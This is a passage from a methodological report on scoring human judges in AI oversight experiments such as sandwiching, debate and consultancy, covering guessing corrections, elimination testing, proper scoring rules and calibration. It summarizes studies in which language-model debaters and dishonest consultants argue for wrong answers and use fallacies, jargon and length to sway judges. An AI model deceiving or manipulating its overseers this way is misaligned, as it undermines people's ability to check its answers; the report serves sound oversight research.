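|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves 20 blank | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Guesses on those 20 too | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 40 |

The plain score gives the second person five extra points for guessing, and the formula score removes them. This works only if the researcher records blanks separately from wrong answers. Counting the first person's 20 blanks as wrong would lower the formula score from 40 to 33.

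### When everyone has to answer

If nobody may leave a blank, then on a test of N questions W is simply N − R, and the formula becomes

formula score = (kR − N)/(k − 1)

Dividing by N gives the corrected score from the knows-or-guesses model. The correction multiplies every score by the same number and subtracts the same amount from each, so the rankings and the results of significance tests stay the same. In a debate experiment where every judge has to choose an answer, formula scoring makes the result easier to interpret but adds no evidence.

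Tests that mix questions with different numbers of options are an exception. For these tests, Frary's version of the formula gives 1 for a right answer and −1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options on that question. Suppose Ann gets eight of ten two-option questions right and five of ten four-option questions, while Ben gets five and eight. Both have 13 right answers, but Ann's formula score is 9.3 and Ben's is 7.3. Ben's five out of ten on the two-option questions is what blind guessing would produce on average, so it adds nothing to his score.

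### The case for allowing blanks

*A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* summarizes the psychometrician Lord's 1975 argument that the formula score measures people's ability more precisely than a count of right answers if they leave blank only the questions on which they would otherwise have guessed at random.

Letting people leave blanks instead of guessing could make scores much more precise. For someone who knows the answers to 40% of a large pool of four-option questions and has no idea about the rest, the corrected score on 100 questions drawn from the pool has a standard deviation of 6.6 points with guessing and 4.9 with blanks. A test of 55 questions with blanks would therefore be as precise as one of 100 with guessing (own arithmetic).

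Leaving questions blank also makes a person's right answers stronger evidence of knowledge. Strashny (2002), in *A New Scoring Algorithm for Multiple-Choice Tests*, starts by assuming that a person is equally likely to know an answer, to have no idea, or to be sure of a wrong one. A right answer to a four-option question then has an 80% chance of reflecting knowledge, or 85% if the person left a tenth of the test blank. These figures depend heavily on the starting assumption. For non-experts on GPQA, the chance was only about a third under the knows-or-guesses model.

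### Why people shouldn't leave blanks, and why they do

Lord's argument needs people to leave the right questions blank, but the formula gives them no reason to leave any. If a person thinks their favorite option has probability q of being right, answering earns an expected

q − (1 − q)/(k − 1) = (kq − 1)/(k − 1)

The option a person thinks most likely out of k can't have a probability below 1/k, so the expected score from choosing it is never negative. It is zero only when all the options seem equally likely. Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, conclude that leaving a blank can at best tie with answering. *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993) agrees and recommends going back to counting right answers. If everyone tried to maximize their score, nobody would have to leave a blank, and the formula would only rescale accuracy.

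Frary reports surveys in which some test-takers wrongly believed that random guessing would lower their formula scores, and others leave blanks because they are timid. An old objection to formula scoring is therefore that it partly measures willingness to take risks.

Partial knowledge makes the problem worse. Someone who can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the rest will on average get five right and ten wrong, for a formula score of 1⅔. A more cautious person with the same knowledge who leaves all 15 blank scores zero. In 1967 the psychologist Frederick Davis proposed that instructions tell people to answer whenever they can rule something out or have a hunch, and to leave a blank only when they would be guessing wildly. Most tests with formula scoring had adopted similar instructions by the time Frary wrote, though people still have to recognize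 when they know nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether people can do better than chance on questions they would leave blank. Frary lists two studies from 1977 in which people did better than chance on questions they had left blank or felt totally ignorant about. A larger study by Angoff and Schrader in 1984 found no reason to think people could do this, but a later reanalysis found above-chance results in one phase of that study. Frary concludes that formula scoring usually does little to improve or harm the quality of the scores.

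Attractive distractors cause a different unfairness. On a four-option question, a person who follows the instructions and confidently chooses a tempting wrong answer loses a third of a point, while someone too timid to answer loses nothing. Frary (1980) compared six ways of answering and scoring in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing on expected multiple-choice test*, and found that misinformation always gives a lower expected score than complete ignorance.

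That may be good for oversight, because an overseer who says "I don't know" can ask for a second opinion, while one who confidently approves a wrong answer may do real harm. However, the penalty of 1/(k − 1) is based on the odds of guessing, so it would match the harm a mistake does only by coincidence.

In *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, Freeman (1952) listed three weaknesses of the model behind the correction formula: partial knowledge, unequal willingness to gamble, and habits of choosing answers in certain positions. Freeman found no clear effect of guessing instructions on a test's validity. The best weights for right answers, wrong answers and blanks would have to come from data on each test, which Freeman thought could be too much work to be practical. Computers now do that work, but a sandwiching study would still need an outside measure of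 participants' knowledge to fit the weights to.

### A false gain from blanks

The method under test in a sandwiching study may change how willing people are to answer, a problem that ordinary exams don't have. Suppose non-experts know the answers to 20 questions out of 100, can narrow another 40 down to two options, and have no idea about the last 40. Working alone, they leave the other 80 blank and get a formula score of 20.

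Then they talk to an assistant that teaches them nothing but makes them confident enough to answer every question. On average they get 50 right and 50 wrong, and their formula score rises to 33. The method appears to have added 13 points of knowledge (own arithmetic). If both groups had had to answer every question, both would have scored 50%, with no gain.

Forcing people to answer every question can also make a method look less helpful than it is. A good method might teach people which answers not to trust, so that they would leave more questions blank if allowed to.

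A study can require people to answer every question and then ask, for each one, whether they would rather have left it blank. The forced answers give the main result. The follow-up responses show whether the two groups differ in caution, and whether the answers people would rather have left blank are right more often than chance. Asking for a numerical confidence rating would give more detail.

### A guessing rate for each question

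Formula scoring gives every four-option question the same chance floor. Item response theory, which test developers use to estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty together, can give each question its own. In the three-parameter model, the probability of a right answer is

P = g + (1 − g)/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. The parameter a determines how sharply the question separates people just below that difficulty from people just above it, and g is the probability that someone of very low ability guesses correctly. When ability equals difficulty, the person's chance of answering correctly is g plus half of 1 − g, which is 62.5% when g is 25%.

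The value of g can be well above or below 1/k. If two of the four options are obviously wrong, even the weakest people choose between the other two, and g is about 50%. If 60% of the weakest people choose a tempting wrong option and the rest guess evenly among all four options, g is 10%.

A wrong value of g distorts the estimated gain. Suppose an oversight method raises accuracy from 55% to 70%. The table shows each score after subtracting g and dividing the result by 1 − g (own arithmetic).

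| Assumed g | Without the method | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 25% | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 40% | 25% | 50% | 25 points |

Estimating g for a question requires many answers from people who find that question very hard. A study with ten or twenty participants can't estimate g reliably, but it could set g at 1/k and check how the results change with other plausible values.

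Better estimates of g wouldn't reveal elimination either, because the model assumes that each question has the same guessing rate for everybody. If an assistant helps people rule out silly options, the guessing rate rises only for the assisted group, and their higher scores show up in the model as greater ability. The model's curve also always rises with ability, so it can't represent a question on which a little knowledge leads people to a tempting wrong answer.

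### Crossing out wrong answers

In elimination testing, people cross out every option they believe is wrong instead of choosing the right one. Coombs, Milholland and Womer introduced the method in 1956. On a question with k options, they gave one point for each wrong option crossed out and deducted k − 1 points for crossing out the right answer.

Random crossing earns nothing on average. An option picked at random is a distractor with probability (k − 1)/k and the right answer with probability 1/k, so the expected score is

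(k − 1)/k × 1 − 1/k × (k − 1) = 0

This holds for each option a person crosses out, so crossing out more of them at random doesn't help.

The same calculation shows what people should do when they know something about the answer. If they think an option has probability q of being right, their expected score from crossing it out is (1 − q) − (k − 1)q = 1 − kq, so they should cross out any option they consider less likely than 1/k. On a four-option question, someone who gives one option a 28% chance and the others 24% each should cross out the other three. A crossed-out option may therefore be one that the person considers only slightly less likely than chance.

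Arnold and Arnold later proposed a different rule. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, describe a version in which a person who crosses out x distractors and keeps the right answer scores

x/((k − x)(k − 1))

Anyone who crosses out the right answer loses 1/(k − 1), whatever else they cross out. The table compares the rules for four options, with the Coombs scores divided by three so that both rules have a maximum of 1.

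| Options crossed out | Coombs | Arnold and Arnold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One distractor | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Two distractors | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All three distractors | 1 | 1 |
| The right answer only | −1 | −0.33 |
| The right answer and one distractor | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| The right answer and two distractors | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Each rule's positive scores match the corrected scores for a format from an earlier section. Arnold and Arnold's rule matches the ordinary four-option question, and the Coombs rule matches the two-option question with a random distractor. Choosing between the rules therefore means deciding how much credit to give partial knowledge.

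They also differ in how much they reward people for reporting their doubt honestly. Suppose someone has narrowed a question down to two equally likely options. Under the Coombs rule, keeping both earns 0.67 and gambling on one earns an expected 0.33, so the person does better by showing their doubt. Under Arnold and Arnold's rule, both choices earn 0.33. If the person leans 60 to 40 towards one option, gambling on it earns an expected 0.47 under either rule. That is still less than they would get for keeping both under the Coombs rule, but more than they would get under Arnold and Arnold's.

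Under Arnold and Arnold's rule, a person trying to maximize their expected score never gains by keeping more than one option. The expected score is (k × the average probability of the options kept − 1)/(k − 1), and that average is highest when the person keeps only the option they think most likely. The rule lets cautious people show doubt without losing points on average, but it doesn't reward them for it. Researchers who want to know which options people can rule out should use the Coombs rule.

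### Medical students who crossed out options

Vanderoost and colleagues compared Arnold and Arnold's rule with negative marking, which is formula scoring with blanks allowed. They studied 683 medical students at KU Leuven in Belgium taking real final exams, which had 40 five-option questions in pediatrics and 80 in gynecology. First-year master's students crossed out options in pediatrics and had negative marking in gynecology. Second-years did the reverse.

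When students could eliminate options, they kept between two and four on about 15 to 19% of the questions. Compared with negative marking, the share of students who left at least one question blank was 28 percentage points lower on average, and the share of questions left blank was about five points lower.

With negative marking in gynecology, women left more blanks than men, averaging 8.4 out of 80 against 6.6 in one sitting and 8.5 against 7.4 in the other. With elimination, women left slightly fewer blanks than men. In pediatrics, the number of blanks did not differ significantly between men and women under either rule.

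Exam scores didn't differ significantly between the two rules after adjustment for grade average, gender and exam sitting. This is expected, since keeping several equally likely options earns the same on average as guessing among them. Vanderoost and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the Coombs rule raised average scores, as one would expect from its extra credit for partial knowledge.

Each course compared students from different years, who also chose their own exam sittings, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. The pattern of blanks was similar in both courses, which makes the year of study a less likely explanation. The evidence that elimination reduced guessing is weaker. The share of questions on which students committed to a single answer was 11 percentage points lower with elimination, but nobody recorded which of the answers they held back would have been guesses.

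About a quarter of the students completed a questionnaire. They reported less stress with elimination but agreed strongly that it took more time. Vanderoost and colleagues say that students preferred elimination, but the average answers to both direct questions about preference were not significantly different from neutral.

More able students may gain more from methods that measure partial knowledge. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) found that these students judged their own knowledge more accurately, and that no method was best for every kind of content. Non-experts in a sandwiching study may therefore need practice questions before they can use elimination well.

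### Trying again after a wrong answer

With answer-until-correct scoring, a person who chooses a wrong option is told it is wrong and tries again. On a four-option question, a right answer earns 1 point on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and nothing on the fourth.

In answer-until-correct scoring, later attempts reveal some partial knowledge, but a blind guesser averages half a point regardless of the number of options. The score also equals the expected accuracy on a two-option version with a random distractor, assuming that people try the options in order of plausibility. If a study reports an answer-until-correct score of 60% next to an ordinary four-option accuracy of 60%, correcting for guessing gives 20% for the first and 47% for the second.

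Telling participants that an answer is wrong gives them a hint from an expert, which isn't allowed in sandwiching. They could pass the hint on to the assistant and get a better answer on the second attempt. The oversight gain should be calculated from first attempts only, and any later attempts should take place after the chat has closed.

### Language models under different scoring rules

*Check The Scoreboard* applied these ideas to 31 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. It used 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU, and SuperGPQA (a harder, graduate-level set). It replaced plain accuracy with six scoring schemes from education and used a reworded accuracy prompt as a control.

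Negative marking barely changed the models' ranking. On ARC, the rank correlation between negative marking and plain accuracy was 0.94, about the same as the 0.93 for the reworded prompt. The correlation was 0.86 for answer-until-correct and 0.80 for two versions of elimination. ARC exaggerates changes in ranking because 19 of the 31 models scored at least 96% on it, so a tiny difference could move a model several places. But elimination and answer-until-correct also produced larger shifts across the three sets together.

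Models, like people, differed in how readily they abstained. GPT models rarely did, while Command R+, an open-weight model from Cohere, abstained more than any other on all three sets. Command R+ scored 62% on MMLU with negative marking. If it had answered everything at its usual accuracy of 75%, its formula score would have been 67% (own arithmetic), so abstaining probably lowered its score. GPT-5 scored 92%, almost exactly as expected from its usual accuracy.

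Some of the changes in rank probably reflect how well a model follows unusual instructions. Llama 3.1 70B answered 75% of the MMLU questions correctly in the usual format but scored only 14% on elimination, which gave credit for the share of distractors crossed out and none if the right answer was crossed out too. Crossing out any two options at random would have earned 33%. *Check The Scoreboard* attributes the low score to a reluctance to eliminate. Whatever the cause, the score is a poor measure of how many wrong answers the model could recognize.

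With answer-until-correct, GPT-5 Nano would have scored about 92% on MMLU if it had chosen at random among the remaining options after each mistake. It scored 88%, which fits the finding that weaker GPT models often failed to change an answer after being told it was wrong.

*Check The Scoreboard* also compared the rankings with votes on LLM Arena, where users compare models' responses. Answer-until-correct often matched the votes best, but it used a median of 45,695 input tokens on SuperGPQA, against 1,602 for plain accuracy. The match may also reflect how well models respond to correction more than what they know, so it isn't a reason to score human overseers this way.

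### Choosing a correction

For most sandwiching studies, the best choice is to require an answer to every question and report both plain accuracy and the corrected score. The share of the gap closed needs no correction if all three scores have the same guessing rate.

Studies with strict time limits may still have blanks because people run out of time. Frary considers such tests one of the two best cases for formula scoring. An equivalent method is to count each unanswered question as 1/k of a right answer, which is what a random guess would have earned on average. Counting these questions as wrong would make a method look better if it helped people finish faster, even if it didn't improve any judgments. If the researcher also wants to measure speed, they can report the number of unfinished questions separately.

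Frary's other case is a very difficult test on which many people have no basis for an answer. GPQA is such a test for non-experts, so letting them leave questions blank could reduce the noise considerably. But the false gain of 13 points shows how much a difference in caution can matter, so it is safer to require an answer to every question and include a "would rather leave blank" button.

Direr's *How to score a multiple choice test?* finds that a short test should give a small positive mark for a blank, while a long one should discourage blanks. In his simulations, encouraging everyone to answer was efficient only with more than about 80 questions. Plain and formula scoring both needed about 30% more questions than the best rule to reach the same precision. But Direr aimed to measure each candidate's ability, whereas a sandwiching study averages over many people and questions, so some of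 the luck in individual scores cancels out.

If the main goal is to measure partial knowledge, people can choose an answer and then cross out options under the Coombs rule. Their chosen answers stay comparable with other studies, while the crossed-out options show what they could rule out. With enough participants, an item-response model can then use the full pattern of crossed-out options, as *Modeling partial knowledge on multiple-choice items using elimination testing* proposes.

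The payment also has to match the scoring rule. Participants who earn a bonus for each right answer and lose nothing for a wrong one should guess whenever they don't know the answer, even if the researcher later corrects their scores for guessing. A study that deducts money for mistakes should start participants with enough that they can't reach zero, because those with no money left to deduct can guess without risk.

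## Asking judges for confidence and scoring it

Asking judges for a probability on each option shows which answers they can reject, as crossing out options does, and also how sure they are about the ones that remain.

Suppose two judges each answer 75% of a set of two-option questions correctly. The first knows half of the answers and flips a coin on the rest. The second is never certain, but favors the right answer on three out of four questions. If both report their confidence honestly, the first says 100% on half of the questions and 50% on the others, while the second says 75% on every question. This helps with oversight because the first judge can tell us which questions need a second opinion.

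Balepur and colleagues list probability scoring as a way to deter guessing and credit it to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who wrote about it in 1965. A year later, Shuford, Albert and Massengill worked out which scoring rules give test-takers a reason to state the probabilities they actually believe.

### The logarithmic and Brier rules

A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The two best-known proper rules are the logarithmic rule and the Brier rule.

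Under the logarithmic rule, the score is

log₂(p)

where p is the probability the person gave to the right answer. The best possible score is 0. Saying 50% always scores −1, and spreading the probability evenly over four options always scores −2. These are the rule's chance floors, in bits. Someone who gives the right answer no chance at all scores minus infinity.

The Brier rule gives a penalty, so lower is better. On a two-option question it is

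(1 − p)²

and saying 50% always costs 0.25. With more options, the usual version adds up the squared errors on all of them.

To see why both rules are proper, suppose a judge believes the first of two answers is right with probability q, but states r. The expected log score is

q log₂(r) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r)

This rises with r as long as r is below q, and falls once r is above q, so the judge does best by saying q. The expected Brier penalty is

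q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The judge controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when r equals q.

Weighting right answers by raw confidence isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a judge who is really q sure of an answer reports confidence r, and earns r points if right and nothing if wrong. The expected score is qr, which is highest when r is 100%. A judge who is 60% sure expects 0.36 points from reporting 60% and 0.60 from reporting 100%. Deducting r points for a wrong answer doesn't fix this, because a judge who is more than 50% sure still expects the most points from reporting 100%.

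The table shows what happens to a judge who is right 78% of the time and always states the same confidence (own arithmetic).

| Stated confidence | Average log score | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.250 |
| 60% | −0.87 | 0.204 |
| 78% | −0.76 | 0.172 |
| 95% | −1.01 | 0.201 |
| 99% | −1.47 | 0.216 |

If this judge always says 95%, they score slightly worse than someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. Saying 95% instead of 78% gains the judge less than 0.3 bits on each right answer and loses more than 2 bits on each wrong one. The Brier rule penalizes overconfidence less. Under it, the judge could say 99% every time and still score better than someone who always says 50%.

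An oversight method can therefore raise accuracy and lower the log score. If people working alone are right 60% of the time and say 60%, they score −0.97. If a method makes them right 78% of the time but 95% confident, they score −1.01. Whether that counts as progress depends on how people use the judgments. If someone just acts on the chosen answer, the method has helped. If people check only the answers the judge was unsure about, most mistakes will now get through.

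Log scores also give credit for partial knowledge, so people who all get about 34% on GPQA can have different average log scores. People who knew 12% of the answers and had no idea about the rest would average −1.76, people who ruled out one distractor on every question would average −1.58, and people who ruled out two distractors on 36% of the questions would average −1.64 (own arithmetic, assuming honest probabilities). The probabilities are even more informative than the scores, because the first group would put 100% on one option or 25% on all four, while the second would put 33% on each of three.

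### Why three kinds of session scored below a coin flip

Michael and colleagues scored their judges with the log rule. They ran 413 debates and consultancies on science fiction stories. Only the debaters and consultants had the full story, but they could show the judges short passages from it. Some debaters and consultants were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, and others were GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model.

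In each round, the judge read the new arguments, stated a probability for each answer, and either stopped or asked for another round. Their final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where t is the number of times they chose to continue. This charge doesn't affect honesty, since it is the same whatever probability the judge states. It gives judges a reason to stop when another round is unlikely to teach them much. For a judge who is 90% sure, another round is worth the charge if it would raise their confidence to 92%.

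The last two columns of the table are this report's own calculations. The first adds back the 0.05 penalty for every round. If the opening round carried no penalty, these figures would be 0.05 lower. The second shows what a judge with the same accuracy would score by always stating that accuracy as their confidence.

| Condition | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Score without the charge | Score if confidence matched accuracy |
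|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | −0.76 | −0.63 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.83 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.72 |

Michael and colleagues remark that in every condition except human debate, the average judge would have scored better by flipping a coin at the start. The scoring penalty explains part of this. Without it, AI consultancy would have scored slightly above the coin-flip score of −1, and AI debate and human consultancy slightly below it.

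But judges who are right three quarters of the time should score well above −1. In each condition, the charge accounts for roughly half of the gap between the actual score and the score in the last column. The rest comes from misplaced confidence, mainly from judges who were nearly certain of a wrong answer. This understates how much misplaced confidence lowers scores, because a judge who knows which answers are doubtful can beat the score in the last column. The two judges at the start of this section were both right 75% of the time, but the one who knew half of the answers would average −0.50 and the other −0.81.

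The judges chose correctly far more often than a coin flip would have, so the low scores don't mean that consultancy taught them nothing. The scores were low because of the probabilities the judges stated, and anyone who used only their choices would have done quite well.

Human debate did best on both measures. Its accuracy advantage over human consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04), and remained so when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.049). They didn't assign sessions to the four conditions at random. They added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through, by which time some participants had left and others had more practice.

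The scores also depend on when judges chose to stop. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round acted as a further penalty on top of the 0.05.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Researchers usually measure it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. The expected calibration error is the average gap, usually weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

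For judges' final answers, Michael and colleagues report an error of 0.11 in human debate and 0.16 or 0.17 in the other three conditions. In all four, judges were overconfident when they claimed to be more than 90% sure. In human debate, judges who claimed at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. At lower confidence, judges were too cautious in human debates and too confident in human consultancies, where dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time.

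Good calibration alone doesn't show that a method works. Someone who says 50% on every question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. When Michael and colleagues looked at judges' probabilities from every round, AI debate had the lowest calibration error, apparently because judges so often stayed between 50% and 60%. The log and Brier scores avoid this problem because they reward judges for being both calibrated and informative.

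### Weighting votes by confidence

Bowman and colleagues asked participants to choose an answer and rate their confidence on a five-step scale from 25% (a blind guess among four options) to 100%. The table compares these ratings with accuracy. Calibration error is in percentage points and weights the five steps equally.

| Who answered | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
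| MMLU, alone | 54% | 57% | 6 |
| MMLU, with the model | 80% | 75% | 12 |
| QuALITY, alone | 38% | 49% | 17 |
| QuALITY, with the model | 75% | 77% | 7 |

On both datasets, the model raised people's confidence more than their accuracy. This improved calibration on QuALITY, because people working alone had been underconfident. It made people overconfident on MMLU, where their confidence when working alone had been close to their accuracy.

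Bowman and colleagues also used the ratings to combine the answers of the four participants in each group. They assumed that someone who chose B with 60% confidence gave each of the other three options about 13%. For each option, they multiplied the four participants' probabilities, and the option with the highest product became the group's answer. A 25% rating had no effect on the result, which is sensible for a participant who is guessing.

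This weighted vote raised assisted accuracy from 75.4% to 78.0% on MMLU and from 76.8% to 86.0% on QuALITY. It raised unassisted accuracy by about nine points on MMLU and one on QuALITY. A fair comparison has to use the vote for both groups or for neither. On MMLU, the oversight gain is 18 points when comparing individuals but only 12 when comparing weighted votes, because combining answers helped the unassisted group more.

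Weighting by confidence gives a lot of influence to people who claim to be certain. If one person is 99% sure of A and three others are each 60% sure of B, A wins, though B would win if the three were each 80% sure (own arithmetic). A is the right result if the 99% is accurate, but a bad one if that person says 99% about everything.

Multiplying the probabilities also treats each person's view as independent evidence. If four people are each 80% sure of the same answer, the product gives a combined confidence of 99.99%. But all four talked to the same assistant, which may have told them the same false thing. On MMLU, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions and was right on only 81% of them. On QuALITY, it reached the maximum on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them.

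The vote was a reasonable way to choose answers, but the confidence it produced was far too high. A researcher would need to check past votes against known answers to know how far to trust each result.

### Letting judges abstain

If mistakes have serious consequences, an unsure judge can pass the question to someone else. Researchers can estimate how well this would work by discarding the least confident answers and measuring the accuracy of the rest.

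Khan and colleagues asked their human judges how confident they were in each answer. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, judges gave 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Overall accuracy was 88%, so about 77% of the other answers must have been right (own arithmetic). The judges' confidence in those answers was below 75%, which fits the finding that people were underconfident after debates. At every confidence cut-off, the answers that met it were more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

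A study can also let people abstain and pay them to do so when they are unsure. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues followed up their single-turn experiment by adding counter-arguments. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could read the passage and selected quotations from it. On some questions they also saw arguments for both answers. They responded on a seven-point slider, with three levels of confidence for each answer and a middle position for abstaining.

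Under the first bonus scheme, a judge earned 15 cents for abstaining. An answer given with full confidence earned 60 cents if it was right and lost 60 cents if it was wrong. The judges abstained less than expected. Some said they didn't like to seem indecisive, or thought their job was to pick an answer. Parrish and colleagues then made abstaining more attractive and promised that nobody would lose their place for abstaining often.

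The table shows which slider position pays best at each level of belief. Parrish and colleagues describe the cut-off for answering as 60% under the first scheme and 75% under the second, but the cut-off calculated from the payments is slightly lower (own arithmetic).

| Best slider position | First scheme | Second scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Below 57% | Below 71% |
| Slightly confident | 57–63% | 71–76% |
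| Moderately confident | 63–67% | 76–81% |
| Fully confident | Above 67% | Above 81% |

These schemes are a coarse kind of proper scoring rule, since each position is the best choice for some range of beliefs. Under the first scheme, "fully confident" covers everything from 67% to certainty. A judge who chose "fully confident" and was wrong a quarter of the time was following the incentives, so we shouldn't call them overconfident.

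Judges responded to the second scheme by abstaining more often. These are the final judgments, in percent.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments, first scheme | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 81 |
| No arguments, second scheme | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 83 |
| With arguments, first scheme | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 78 |
| With arguments, second scheme | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 | 83 |

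When judges had arguments, they abstained on 15 more questions per hundred under the second scheme. These abstentions replaced about seven or eight right answers and about seven wrong ones, so judges seem to have given up answers that were about as likely to be wrong as right. Without arguments, about two thirds of the answers they gave up would have been right, still below the 71% cut-off. But the second scheme always came later, when the judges had more practice, so the payments may not explain the whole change.

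Debate didn't help under either scheme. Arguments seemed to make judges slightly less accurate under the first, though the difference wasn't significant, and it disappeared under the second. If Parrish and colleagues had offered one scheme to judges with arguments and the other to judges without, the payments could have created a difference unrelated to debate.

### When confidence carries no information

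Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that people's confidence can be almost useless. Each of 369 participants read one debate between language models about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a persuasive trick: fallacies, jargon, extra length, or repeated appeals to facts from its opening statement. On average, the tricks moved people's choices 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

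Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The 107 people who chose 6 or 7 were right less than half the time, and accuracy didn't differ meaningfully between levels of confidence. In the debates with a trick, more confident people were slightly more likely to side with the trickster (p = 0.048).

The result is less surprising given how poorly participants did overall. Liu and colleagues report 63% accuracy when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, or about 52% overall. If people have learned almost nothing, their confidence can't be much of a guide to which answers are right. With 107 people, the margin of error is more than nine percentage points either way, so the most confident participants may have been no worse than the rest.

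The choice of stories may have added to the confident mistakes. There were only four, and accuracy ranged from 72% on the easiest to 29% on the hardest. If a story leads most readers to suspect the wrong person, some will be confident and wrong however the debate goes. Liu and colleagues made the innocent suspect the person whom readers of the original mystery suspected most often. They also kept only the manipulated debates that had swayed at least one language model, which makes the experiment a hard test of debate.

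Unlike Liu and colleagues' participants, Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice, had passed a selection test, and could see which quotations came directly from the story. Liu and colleagues' participants had one practice round and then a single debate. Their 50-cent bonus for choosing the right side didn't depend on the confidence they stated, so they had no financial reason to think hard about the rating.

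Results from a seven-point scale are also harder to interpret. We can check whether accuracy rises with the rating, but we can't calculate a log score because the ratings have no stated probabilities. If a 6 meant 90%, judges who chose it and were right half the time would average −1.74 bits, well below the −1 bit they would get by answering 50%.

### Limits on the allowed answers

Researchers who use the log rule have to decide how to handle people who say 100%, because anyone who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. Bowman and colleagues replaced 100% with 99%. Without that change, one person who said 100% could have ruled out every other answer in the weighted vote. Khan and colleagues let their human judges state only values between 5% and 95%.

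The choice of limit can determine whether a judge scores better than chance. Suppose a judge says 100% on every two-option question and is wrong on one in ten. If the researcher counts 100% as 99%, the judge averages −0.68. If the researcher counts it as 99.9%, the judge averages −1.00, the same as answering 50% every time (own arithmetic). It is therefore better to set the limit before collecting data and build it into the response form, so that judges know how much a mistake will lower their score.

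A limit of 95% has a drawback too, because judges who are right 99% of the time can't report that much confidence and will look underconfident. A method that makes people almost certain, for good reason, will get too little credit.

The Brier rule needs no limit, because the worst penalty on a two-option question is 1. It is also less sensitive to single mistakes. Under the log rule, one wrong answer at 99% is penalized 6.6 bits. That would lower the average score of Michael and colleagues' 76 AI consultancies by 0.09, more than the penalty for an extra round. A small study could report both scores and check that the same method does better on each.

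### Too few answers in each bin

Even perfectly calibrated judges will almost always show some calibration error in a real sample. If 15 answers have a stated confidence of 75%, the share that are right will usually be a little above or below 75% by luck, and the calculation counts that gap as error.

If perfectly calibrated judges spread their answers evenly over five bins between 50% and 100%, their expected calibration error would be about 0.08 with 76 answers and about 0.06 with 154 (own arithmetic). Michael and colleagues' study had 76 AI consultancies and 154 human debates, so the difference in sample size could explain about 0.02 of the 0.06 gap in calibration error between the two.

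Using fewer bins helps, as long as they don't mix very different levels of confidence. Michael and colleagues drew their calibration curves using the probabilities from every round, which gave them more data. But a judge who is wrong in round two is often still wrong in round three, so the extra points add less information than the same number of new sessions would. Log and Brier scores don't need bins, which is another reason to prefer them as the main measure of confidence.

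### Training and incentives

People need practice to use probabilities well. Bowman and colleagues, citing a 1980 study by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, expected calibration training to improve their participants' ratings and thought the training might also make the weighted vote more accurate. Michael and colleagues' judges remained overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%, even though they saw the right answer after every session and their screen showed the score they would get for each answer if it turned out to be right.

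In a sandwiching study, this practice should use separate questions, and the assisted and unassisted groups should get the same amount of it. Otherwise, better calibration in the assisted group might come from the practice instead of the oversight method.

As with formula scoring, the incentives have to match the scoring rule. Bowman and colleagues told participants that confident mistakes were much worse than uncertain ones, but didn't pay them for accuracy. Michael and colleagues paid by the hour and ranked the judges by average score. A judge who wants the best average should report their true confidence, but one who mainly wants first place may do better by exaggerating it and hoping to get lucky. Paying a small bonus for each person's own score, on top of a fixed wage, avoids that competition.

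A researcher can correct for consistent overconfidence afterwards. If answers given with 95% confidence are right 78% of the time on practice questions, the researcher can treat later ratings of 95% as 78%. The judge in the first example would then score −0.76 instead of −1.01, without having learned anything new. The changes in log-odds that Recchia and colleagues measured would also be smaller. The correction has to come from questions that don't count towards the result, and from the same condition, since people may be well calibrated when working alone and overconfident with a persuasive assistant. It may also stop working if the assistant changes. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer, but only 60% of the time when a person did, so a correction based on GPT-4 would have left their confidence far too high when a person argued for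 the wrong answer.

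## Deciding whether a gain is a real oversight improvement

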